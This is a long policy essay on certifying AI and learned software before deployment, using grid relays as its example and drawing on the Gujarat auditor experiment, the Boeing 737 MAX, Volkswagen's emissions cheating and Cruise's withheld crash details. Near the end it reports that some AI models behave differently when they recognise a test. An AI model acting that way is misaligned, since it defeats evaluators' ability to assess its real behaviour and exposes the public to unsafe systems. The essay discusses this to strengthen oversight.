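Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 to create a federal testing programme in the Department of Energy. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes the bill as forbidding deployment until a model meets safety criteria. MeriTalk describes a weaker requirement that developers take part and submit information before deployment. MeriTalk's reading is probably right, because the bill's prohibition appears to apply to developers who refuse to take part, not to those whose models perform badly. If so, a developer that took part could release a model that had failed every test. Congress could turn the programme into approval regulation by adding one sentence that made release depend on the test results.

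The first draft of California's SB 813 combined private certifiers with Scherer's incentive. The attorney general would designate the certifiers, and developers with a certificate from one of them would have a defence if sued over harm their AI had caused. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state, which would help officials identify them, but it sets no standard for the systems the auditors examine.

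In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that President Trump and several technology companies had signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, as are the agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic have since 2024 given a US government institute access to their models before release. Government testers may find problems that a company missed, and a company that had promised access would probably be embarrassed to ignore a serious warning, but it could legally do so.

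### The case against approval

People can lose out while a system waits for approval. If a learned relay program would save nine transformers a year, each year of waiting means losing nine transformers. Testing the relay need take only a few months. Most of the avoidable delay would come from paperwork and queues, which a government can shorten by hiring more reviewers and setting deadlines.

A regulator can also approve a product early and require further studies afterwards. Drug regulators often do this, but companies don't always complete the studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments. An early certificate for a relay should therefore expire automatically unless the manufacturer delivers the remaining evidence.

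The cost objection is mostly about tests, which cost far more than the agency's decision. It is stronger when the developer sells fewer units. If certification cost $5 million, a manufacturer that sold 10,000 relays would pay $500 for each, which a grid operator protecting an expensive transformer could easily accept. A manufacturer that sold 100 specialised relays would pay $50,000 for each and might give up. A government could reduce this cost by running a shared test laboratory. The objection is weak for the largest AI developers, because even a $50 million assessment would be 0.5% of the $10 billion in spending that brings a company into the FRONTIER Act's top level.

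Large firms can afford compliance departments, so approval may protect them from smaller competitors. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with few firms. If they are right, a regulator might come to prefer a market that a few companies control.

It would be better to subsidise tests for small developers than to exempt them. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act partly exempt them, but software from a small company can burn out an electrical transformer as easily as software from a large one. A rule based on functions also helps small firms in a way that a rule based on models does not, because a short threshold program is much cheaper to certify than a neural network, and a company with a few good engineers can write one.

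The most serious practical objection is that too few people have the necessary expertise. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar exists for AI. The FRONTIER Act's drafters evidently expected a shortage of verifiers. The largest developers would not have to hire one until a year after the first verifier with spare capacity was licensed, and a congressional watchdog would report every year on how many verifiers there were and whether they could meet demand.

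Verifiers could subcontract specialised work, and private bodies can usually pay more than a government can. But developers also want to hire the people who know how to test a frontier model's hacking ability. A short list of functions eases this shortage. Testing relays takes power engineers and statisticians, who are easier to find, so the scarce AI specialists could concentrate on the few models that need them.

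Some critics argue that strict rules would drive companies abroad, but moving would gain them little if the rules apply where a system is used, such as at a substation, because foreign manufacturers would need the same certificate as domestic ones. The history of medicines also suggests that countries don't always converge on weaker rules. European countries once approved drugs on less evidence than the United States did, but they moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider the European standard stricter.

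Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval can exist alongside lawsuits and company policies, which some people think make it unnecessary. A patient can sue the manufacturer of an approved drug, and a grid operator could sue the manufacturer of a certified relay.

### Can regulators keep pace?

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the state laws by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The EU's experience gives this argument some support. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed the deadline, which contributed to the EU postponing its rules for Annex III uses by 16 months.

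A delay of that length would be serious for a test of general-purpose models. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about tenfold in 16 months. This is a good reason for the law to require testing and let an agency choose and replace the tests.

The European delay is weaker evidence against a mandate for relays. CEN and CENELEC had to write standards that would suit school admissions, border control and power grids all at once. A committee of power engineers writing a test for one device would have a much smaller job, and a better AI model would not change the current that damages a transformer.

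The lack of a common standard is a problem even for relays, because a manufacturer that assesses its own relay must then choose the metrics and thresholds as well as run the tests. A regulator could avoid this by publishing a simple interim test with a strict limit on the failure rate, and letting manufacturers use the better test once the committee has finished it.

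## Keeping the certifier independent of the companies it certifies

A certifier with a good test and the legal power to refuse approval can still approve unsafe systems if it has come to serve the companies it should be checking. This is called regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines it as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. Influence alone is not capture, since a relay manufacturer that explains fault currents to a certifier may improve the test. The manufacturer has captured the certifier if its influence leads to a test that passes relays that don't protect transformers.

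### How a certifier comes to depend on industry

Money is the most obvious way for companies to influence their certifier. If manufacturers choose and pay the laboratory that tests their relays, a laboratory known for strictness will lose customers. The laboratory therefore has a reason to interpret doubtful results in the manufacturer's favor, even if nobody offers a bribe.

A certifier may also depend on the companies for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions. Officials who recognise how little they know turn to experts, many of whom work for the companies. An examiner who understands both relays and neural networks could probably earn more at a manufacturer, and may be assessing the work of a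 future employer.

Companies can also influence the rules while they are being written. If manufacturers' engineers write the standard, they may choose to test for faults that their existing products already detect. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed described industry attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening an exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold for advanced ones.

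Capture can happen without anyone intending harm. Wei and colleagues use the term "cultural capture" for cases in which officials and companies share assumptions because they have similar backgrounds, know the same people or respect the same kinds of success. A law against bribery would not prevent this kind of capture.

A private certifier is harder to keep independent than a drug regulator because it relies on the company it certifies for its next contract. In drug regulation the company is the dependent party, since it needs the regulator's next approval, as Carpenter notes in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

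### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that changing how inspectors are paid can make them more honest comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran there with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution in three seasons each year and reported to the regulator.

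Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, since factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

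The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
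- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of these plants without warning their auditors.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement doesn't seem to have come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

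Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations, so these plants risked the most from an honest report.

The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced the parts together. Other evidence from the trial suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues also explain why the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, a factory could bribe even a well-paid auditor for a good report. Without random assignment, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would also achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements.

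Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. They probably apply well to relays, because a second laboratory can test a relay with the same simulated faults and compare the results. The findings are a weaker guide to judgements such as whether a developer's safeguards are sufficient, because two honest reviewers might disagree.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further than letting a company pay its inspector by allowing some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, to check on the agency's behalf whether aircraft meet FAA requirements. This is attractive because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best, but it also means that the FAA may not hear about a problem unless a Boeing employee reports it.

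The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this arrangement failed with MCAS, new flight-control software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the wings meet the air.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance was based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing had no legal duty to disclose the result.

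In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed. Another representative asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could make MCAS fail, and in 2016 a representative raised concerns about whether pilots could handle repeated activations. Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS still relying on one sensor.

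Boeing managers approved a redesign in March 2016 that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's stabilizer at low speed. Hours later, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019. In both cases, false sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people.

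Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. Compliance gave little protection because the safety argument relied on pilots to correct a malfunction, and Boeing's own test had cast doubt on whether they could do so in time. The aircraft could meet its written requirements, and so pass verification, but still fail validation. Boeing and the FAA had also failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny.

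The committee blamed regulatory capture, among other causes. Staff of its Democratic majority wrote the report, but much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own documents. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In several cases, FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing.

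Capture was only part of the problem at the FAA. Its offices also communicated poorly with each other, and even a completely independent official could not have assessed a redesign that nobody had mentioned. A mandate should therefore require companies to disclose any test result that contradicts an assumption in their safety case. A regulator that has to delegate some of the testing should still decide for itself which functions are new and which are safety-critical, since those decisions determine how much scrutiny each function gets.

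### Shopping for a certifier

A company that can choose its certifier can keep applying to different certifiers until one approves its product. Suppose each certifier catches an unsafe relay 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that ten certifiers all reject the relay is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the manufacturer has about a 65% chance of getting at least one certificate, even if every certifier is honest and fairly competent.

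A shared record of refusals lets the regulator limit a manufacturer's repeated attempts to get a faulty relay certified. The regulator could treat the first refusal as final until the manufacturer fixes the fault, which would reduce the faulty relay's chance of passing to 10%. But certifiers may also refuse a safe relay by mistake, so it would be better to allow an appeal in which two more certifiers must both approve the relay.

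The table compares these rules under the assumptions that each certifier wrongly refuses 5% of safe relays and that 20% of the relays manufacturers submit are unsafe.

| Rule | Unsafe relays that pass | Safe relays refused | Share of certified relays that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tries, no shared record | 65% | Almost none | 14% |
| One try, no appeal | 10% | 5% | 2.6% |
| One try, then an appeal to two certifiers | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2.7% |

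Nine in ten of the safe relays that would have been refused after a single test pass on appeal, along with very few extra unsafe ones. The record reduces the share of certified relays that are unsafe from about one in seven to about one in 37, so a grid operator can put more trust in a certificate.

The record has to stay with the product when its name changes or its code changes slightly. Otherwise, a manufacturer could escape a refusal by relabelling the relay. A manufacturer that has really fixed the fault should get a new test, with faults it has not seen.

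Real certifiers are not fully independent of each other. If they all use the same simulated faults, a relay that fails one test will probably fail the others, so shopping around for a certifier will help the manufacturer less. The manufacturer may also learn from each refusal and adjust the relay to pass the next test without making it safer.

Differences in strictness are a bigger problem. Suppose nine of the ten certifiers catch every unsafe relay and the tenth catches none. The average catch rate is still 90%, but a manufacturer with an unsafe relay is certain to pass if it tries all ten. If it knows which one is lenient, it can go there first and never appear in the record of refusals. Random assignment would reduce its chance of passing to 10%, provided it couldn't draw another certifier after a refusal. This is a good reason to combine the shared record with the Gujarat system.

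### Industry influence on AI rules

Few AI certifiers exist yet, so AI researchers have mostly studied how companies influence policy. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts about industry's influence on US policy. The experts mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which issues policymakers consider) in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence through academic research in 10.

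Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all, whereas public discussion of capture often concerns large companies that seek strict rules to keep out competitors. Most also thought US policy on general-purpose AI had not yet been captured, although many were concerned about the level of industry influence. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops such models, so the study is better evidence of what outside observers believed than of what companies were trying to do.

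Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, take a more alarmed view. They listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 examples in 100 news articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits. The most common patterns included companies breaking existing laws or interpreting them in disputed ways, and claims that regulation stifles innovation. Under Wei and colleagues' stricter definition, many of these examples would count as attempts at influence rather than capture, because a complaint about regulation amounts to capture only if it leads to a worse rule.

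*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of the theory that companies overwhelm officials with technical information. It examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal consultations about AI. Among comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations supplied more research and legal sources.

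That result is evidence against the idea that companies can control what officials know through public comments alone. But it doesn't cover private meetings, and a company that cites fewer sources isn't necessarily less persuasive. Tran and colleagues describe earlier research which found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters had disproportionate influence on final rules in other fields.

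### When companies ask for regulation

At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported a proposal by Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, for an international AI agency. In *Controlling AI* (2023), Marcus welcomed the support but worried that governments would write rules that protected established companies and did too little for everyone else.

A large developer may support regulation because it can afford compliance and its smaller competitors can't, or support a weak law in the hope of avoiding a stronger one. Alternatively, its leaders may be worried about the risks and want rules that bind their rivals too, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers. Marcus, who sat next to Altman at the hearing, thought Altman was at least partly sincere. But he argued that this mattered little, because other companies would make their own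 decisions and governments had to write good rules in any case.

The industry's history gives some support to the more generous reading. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. It puts more weight on the risk that other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry, would pressure a central regulator. Similarly, a manufacturer of conventional relays might press the certifier to refuse a learned relay that was safer.

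The content of a law is better evidence of capture than the motives of its supporters. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois would be a poor way to keep out start-ups, since the heaviest duties in California and Illinois fall on companies with large revenues. But these laws never block a release because of a failed test, so a developer gives up little by endorsing them. A developer's support for a law that let officials refuse its product would be much stronger evidence of sincerity. A rule that matches what one group wants is not necessarily captured, as Carpenter has argued in other work.

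### Is a captured certificate better than none?

Some people who want AI development to slow down think even a captured regulator would help, because paperwork takes time and wrongly approving a dangerous model does not make it more dangerous. Critics reply that approval would shield companies from blame for risks nobody had noticed. They also fear that large developers could afford to comply while small groups doing safety research would have to stop.

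Whether a captured certifier is worse than none depends on how much people rely on its certificate. Suppose a learned relay fails once in 100 faults, ten times as often as the rules allow, and each relay meets one fault a year. Without a certificate, a cautious grid operator might try 100 relays and expect one failure a year. If a captured certifier approved the relay and the operator installed 10,000, it should expect 100 failures a year. Delaying installation by six months for approval would do little to offset the additional failures.

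A chat model is different because a developer might release it to millions of people even without a certificate. False assurance would then attract fewer additional users, and a delay could be more valuable. But the delay only postpones the harm by a few months unless someone uses the time to fix the model or prepare for its release.

A bad certificate can also weaken other protections. Under Scherer's proposal, certification would reduce a company's liability, so a certifier captured by industry would shield the company from some lawsuits. Officials may also be slow to admit that a product they approved is unsafe. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the EU and Canada had already done so.

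For dangerous functions, a certifier captured by the companies it certifies is likely to do more harm than good. The argument that certification at least delays release is stronger for general-purpose models, but a legislature that wants a delay could set a fixed waiting period without certifying the model as safe.

### Current audit laws compared with Gujarat

Illinois forbids payment by result, so a developer there cannot offer its auditor a bonus for a favourable report. But the developer still pays the auditor, who therefore still has an interest in keeping the client. The licences that the FRONTIER Act would require may not be enough to keep auditors independent either. Gujarat's auditors also needed official certification and could lose it, yet more than a quarter of their audits under the old system falsely reported compliance.

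A legislature could copy the Gujarat system by collecting a fee from every developer, paying auditors from a common fund and assigning them at random. It could also have a second auditor repeat a random fifth of the work. For a relay, repeating a fifth of a 3,000-fault test would take only ten minutes at one simulated fault a second. Rechecking tests of a general-purpose model would take more work, and the second auditor would need access to the same version of the model with the same safeguards.

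Random assignment would also be less effective for the largest AI developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas only a few organisations may be able to assess a frontier model. With so few, each developer would soon know all the possible auditors, and the auditors would know which developers might hire them later. The common fund would still help, because no auditor would depend on a single developer for its fees.

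None of the Gujarat reforms dealt with auditors who hope to work for the company they are assessing. A law could make them wait a year or two before accepting such a job. That would be reasonable for the people who sign the assessment, but applying it to every junior tester could make the shortage of experts worse.

Honest audits also need to have consequences for the company being audited. The Gujarat regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, so a truthful report gave the owner a reason to reduce pollution. In Illinois, an unfavorable audit does not stop a release, so better incentives for auditors would give officials and the public more accurate information but would influence developers less.

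The EU's AI Act makes it harder for a provider to shop among certifiers. Notified bodies must tell each other which certificates they have refused, and a provider must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another body. However, the provider still chooses which body to apply to, so it can look for a lenient one. The manufacturer of a learned relay would not need a notified body, because the Act lets it assess its own product. Its engineers would answer only to their employer, whereas Boeing's authorized representatives at least had a formal duty to act for the FAA.

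## Stopping uncertified software from reaching dangerous functions

An honest certifier can refuse to approve a relay program, but this protects a transformer only if no one then installs the program in a substation. The weakest safeguards punish a company after it installs the program, while the strongest would make the substation's equipment unable to run it.

### Penalties and liability

A fine deters a company only if the amount, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds what the company saves by breaking the rule. If certifying a relay costs $5 million and the regulator catches one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed $50 million. A fine of $3 million, the most that Illinois can seek for a repeat violation of its law on AI models, would cost the relay's manufacturer only $300,000 on average.

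The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the main duties on high-risk systems. By the same arithmetic, and treating euros and dollars as equal, these fines would deter only manufacturers with a turnover above about €1.7 billion. Lawsuits and lost customers add to the cost of breaking the rule, but a company can't pay more than it owns.

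A regulator can make violations easier to catch by requiring the company to produce its evidence. American carmakers, for example, certify their own vehicles. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered Tesla to show under oath that its car without a steering wheel meets federal standards, with $139 million at stake for the company. Such an order is useful, but the product may already be in use by the time a regulator becomes suspicious.

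### Inspection and purchasing rules

An inspector can copy the software from a relay and compute its hash, a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. If the hash differs from the one on the certificate, the relay isn't running the certified version. The inspector should read the memory directly, because malicious software could report the certified hash.

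Random checks find common violations quickly. If 1% of an operator's 10,000 relays run uncertified software, checking 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If an intruder has changed only one relay, the same 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it. Random inspection is therefore good at catching an operator that cuts costs everywhere, but poor at catching an attacker who needs to control only one breaker.

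Inspectors also need to arrive without much warning. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes an American bill against AI chip smuggling for mentioning "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and unannounced rechecks were part of the system that made Gujarat's auditors more honest.

A purchasing rule stops an uncertified relay before anyone installs it. A government could forbid grid operators to buy such relays, or to connect a wind farm whose equipment lacks certificates. A country has few grid operators, so a regulator can watch them more easily than it can watch every supplier in the world. But the rule applies only at purchase, and the attackers in Poland replaced the firmware of equipment that was already installed.

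### Software that needs a signature

To stop anyone from replacing its software later, the relay has to check that software. It can do this with a digital signature, which uses two mathematically linked keys. The certifier keeps the private key secret, and the manufacturer builds the public key into every relay.

1. The certifier tests the program, computes its hash and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature.
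2. The manufacturer loads the program and the signature into the relay.
3. Each time the relay starts, a small program in permanent memory computes the hash again and uses the public key to check the signature against it.
4. If they don't match, the relay refuses to run the program and falls back on the last certified version.

Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a different program, so the relay can confirm that it is running exactly what the certifier approved. That doesn't show the program is safe, and a captured certifier's signature would still be valid. The signature doesn't cover the trip thresholds unless the certifier signs those too. Manufacturers often sign their own firmware already, but those signatures show only where the software came from, so a mandate would need to require the certifier's signature as well.

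A thief who gets the private key can sign any program, and every relay that trusts the key will accept it. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and became public in 2010, included Windows drivers with valid signatures from two Taiwanese companies, whose keys the attackers had apparently stolen. A certifier can revoke a stolen key, but a relay with no outside connection won't receive the revocation until an engineer visits it. The certifier must also re-sign all the legitimate software with a new key. Requiring signatures from two organisations that store their keys separately would be safer, because a thief would have to steal both keys.

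Even if nobody steals a key, the guarantee is weaker because many older devices can't check signatures. If relays last 30 years and an operator replaces them only when they wear out, about two-thirds of the old ones will still be in service ten years after the rule takes effect. In newer devices the check may be switched off or faulty, as it was in Poland. An old certified version with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so relays should block downgrades to versions the certifier has withdrawn.

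### Proposed chips that check compliance

Some researchers want AI chips to check what a program does as well as who approved it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), this processor would monitor every instruction and data transfer and could prove to outsiders, without revealing the owner's data, that the chip had stayed within agreed limits. The limits might apply to the chip's location or the number of operations in a training run, and either the owner or a group of states could set them.

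These chips would go into the data centres that train and run large models, not into substations. They could stop a developer from exceeding a computing limit or running a model without a licence, but they could not show that a relay program was safe, because a count of operations cannot be used to predict when a breaker will open. The design is still a concept. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 ideas of this kind by whether they monitor what a chip does, verify what its owner claims or enforce a rule.

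Outsiders would have to trust the guarantee processor, so someone must check that factories build it correctly. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want an international body to oversee production, with separate testers for every guarantee processor. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished devices in detail, perhaps one in 1,000. If an attacker slips n altered chips into production, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

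1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^n

The chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is 63% if 1,000 chips have been altered and 95% if 3,000 have, but only 0.1% if one has. The sample would therefore be a reasonable defence against someone secretly training a large model, which takes many chips. It would be a poor defence against theft because, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model.

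A stolen key could do even more damage here than in a power grid, because whoever can sign new rules controls every chip that accepts them. If several states had to sign each change, a thief would need several keys. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar safeguard against backdoors. Two rival blocs would each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock itself whenever the two processors produced different results.

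Chips made before the scheme began would have no guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie propose registering them but expect small numbers to go unregistered. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the security problems of on-chip checks as severe and unsolved, and warns that correcting a flaw could mean replacing millions of chips.

The Chip Security Act, the bill Rehman criticises, is the closest the United States has come to requiring anything like this, and it deals only with location. Within a year of becoming law, it would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone had diverted them illegally. The options include inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The chip industry's trade association called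 such mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

### Cheating the test

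None of these methods helps if the certified software behaves well only during the test. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it detected an emissions test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The official test followed a fixed procedure, which the software recognised from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, as Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reported. Volkswagen faced a recall of 11 million cars worldwide, according to *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*, from the campaign group Transport & Environment.

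The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted the project that exposed the cars to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean. It chose cars sold in the United States as examples, and in spring 2013 researchers at West Virginia University tested three of them in a laboratory and on the road. On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The EPA's programme for checking cars in use, which tested only a few dozen a year, had not detected a problem.

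The university submitted its final report in May 2014, and Volkswagen notified regulators of a voluntary recall that December. The company's engineers did not admit the deception to California's air regulator until September 2015, according to a timeline by the university's emissions centre (CAFEE, 2019). Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, in addition to a multi-billion-dollar settlement over the cars.

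Within weeks of the admission, the EPA announced that it would screen for such software and told manufacturers it might require additional tests. The EU had already been preparing a road test, and from September 2017 it required new car models to pass one with a portable instrument attached. Road testing is a good remedy because traffic and weather vary from trip to trip, so software has no fixed procedure to recognise.

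The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) says that some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. A certifier who relied only on laboratory results could therefore approve a model that would be unsafe in use, just as regulators approved Volkswagen's cars.

People at Volkswagen designed software to cheat emissions tests, but a model may learn during training to behave differently in tests even if no engineer intended it. A law against deliberate cheating would not cover such a model, so its developer should be held responsible for any dangerous difference between its behaviour in tests and in use, whatever the cause. The difference may also be harder to fix. Regulators approved modifications for many of Volkswagen's cars, but a neural network has no separate piece of code for the developer to remove.

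Comparing test results with records of ordinary use can reveal the gap in both cases, as it did with OpenAI's model for long tasks. The comparison was easier for cars because they polluted on every trip, so the researchers needed to test only a few. A model might have a chance to cause grave harm only once in a million tasks, so months of records could contain no example.

### Withholding facts

A company can also pass an honest test and then hide what happens in use. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

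The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses taxi services of this kind, recounted what followed in its *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023). A Cruise employee phoned the commission the next day and described the collision but not the dragging. On 11 October, commission staff met the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, and learned that the DMV was trying to obtain a longer video. Cruise gave the commission the full video on 19 October. Five days later, the company wrote on its blog that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators.

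NHTSA also received an incomplete account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees tried to play the video in an online meeting, but technical difficulties kept the dragging from appearing. They sent NHTSA the video that afternoon, but the company's written report left out the dragging, and Cruise did not correct it. A regulator with hundreds of reports to read might never have opened the video file.

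Cruise paid the CPUC $112,500, the maximum penalty of $7,500 for each of 15 days (Claims Journal, 2024). It also paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA (Chapman, 2024, in *NHTSA*) and a criminal fine of $500,000. The total of about $2.1 million was small for a subsidiary of General Motors.

Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more. On 24 October, the DMV suspended them immediately, citing the cars' safety and Cruise's misrepresentations, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country. A regulator that issues permits can also impose narrower limits. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) describes one such limit, a ban on Waymo's driverless cars using California freeways.

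The omission was discovered because two agencies compared information and one asked for the raw recording. A relay mandate could go further by requiring each relay to send the regulator its own record of every trip, so that no employee has to decide whether to mention an embarrassing detail.

Some omissions leave no record, so regulators depend on employees to report them. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected for illegal chip exports and protect them from retaliation. A similar law for certification might have encouraged one of the four Boeing representatives who knew about the test pilot's slow response to tell the FAA.

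### Relabelling the product

California requires a permit for autonomous vehicles, which it defines as Level 3 or above on a standard industry scale. Cars at these levels can drive themselves in specified conditions without human input. At Level 2, the software can steer and brake, but a person must watch the road at all times. Insurance Journal's *No Mention of Robotaxi as Tesla Launches Ride-Hailing in San Francisco* (2025) explains that Level 2 cars don't need the permit because the state expects the driver to be in control. A company can therefore avoid the permit by saying that its software needs supervision.

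In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco without the state's permit for testing autonomous cars. It promoted the cars as self-driving but told the state that they needed constant monitoring and so were not autonomous. Twenty other companies had the permit, which required them to report every crash and every time a person took over during testing. Witnesses saw Uber's cars fail to stop at red lights. California's Department of Motor Vehicles moved to revoke the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber withdrew them a week after the launch, according to Thanawala (2016), in *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*.

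Tesla has had more success with the same argument. Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022) reports that the DMV was already reconsidering in January 2022 whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software belonged under its autonomous-vehicle rules. Four years later, Tesla was running a ride-hailing service in the San Francisco area with the kind of permit a limousine company uses, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). A state official confirmed to Electrek (2026) that the service was exempt from the reporting rules for autonomous vehicles. The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms* reports that Tesla had also opposed extending those rules to Level 2 systems, saying this would be burdensome.

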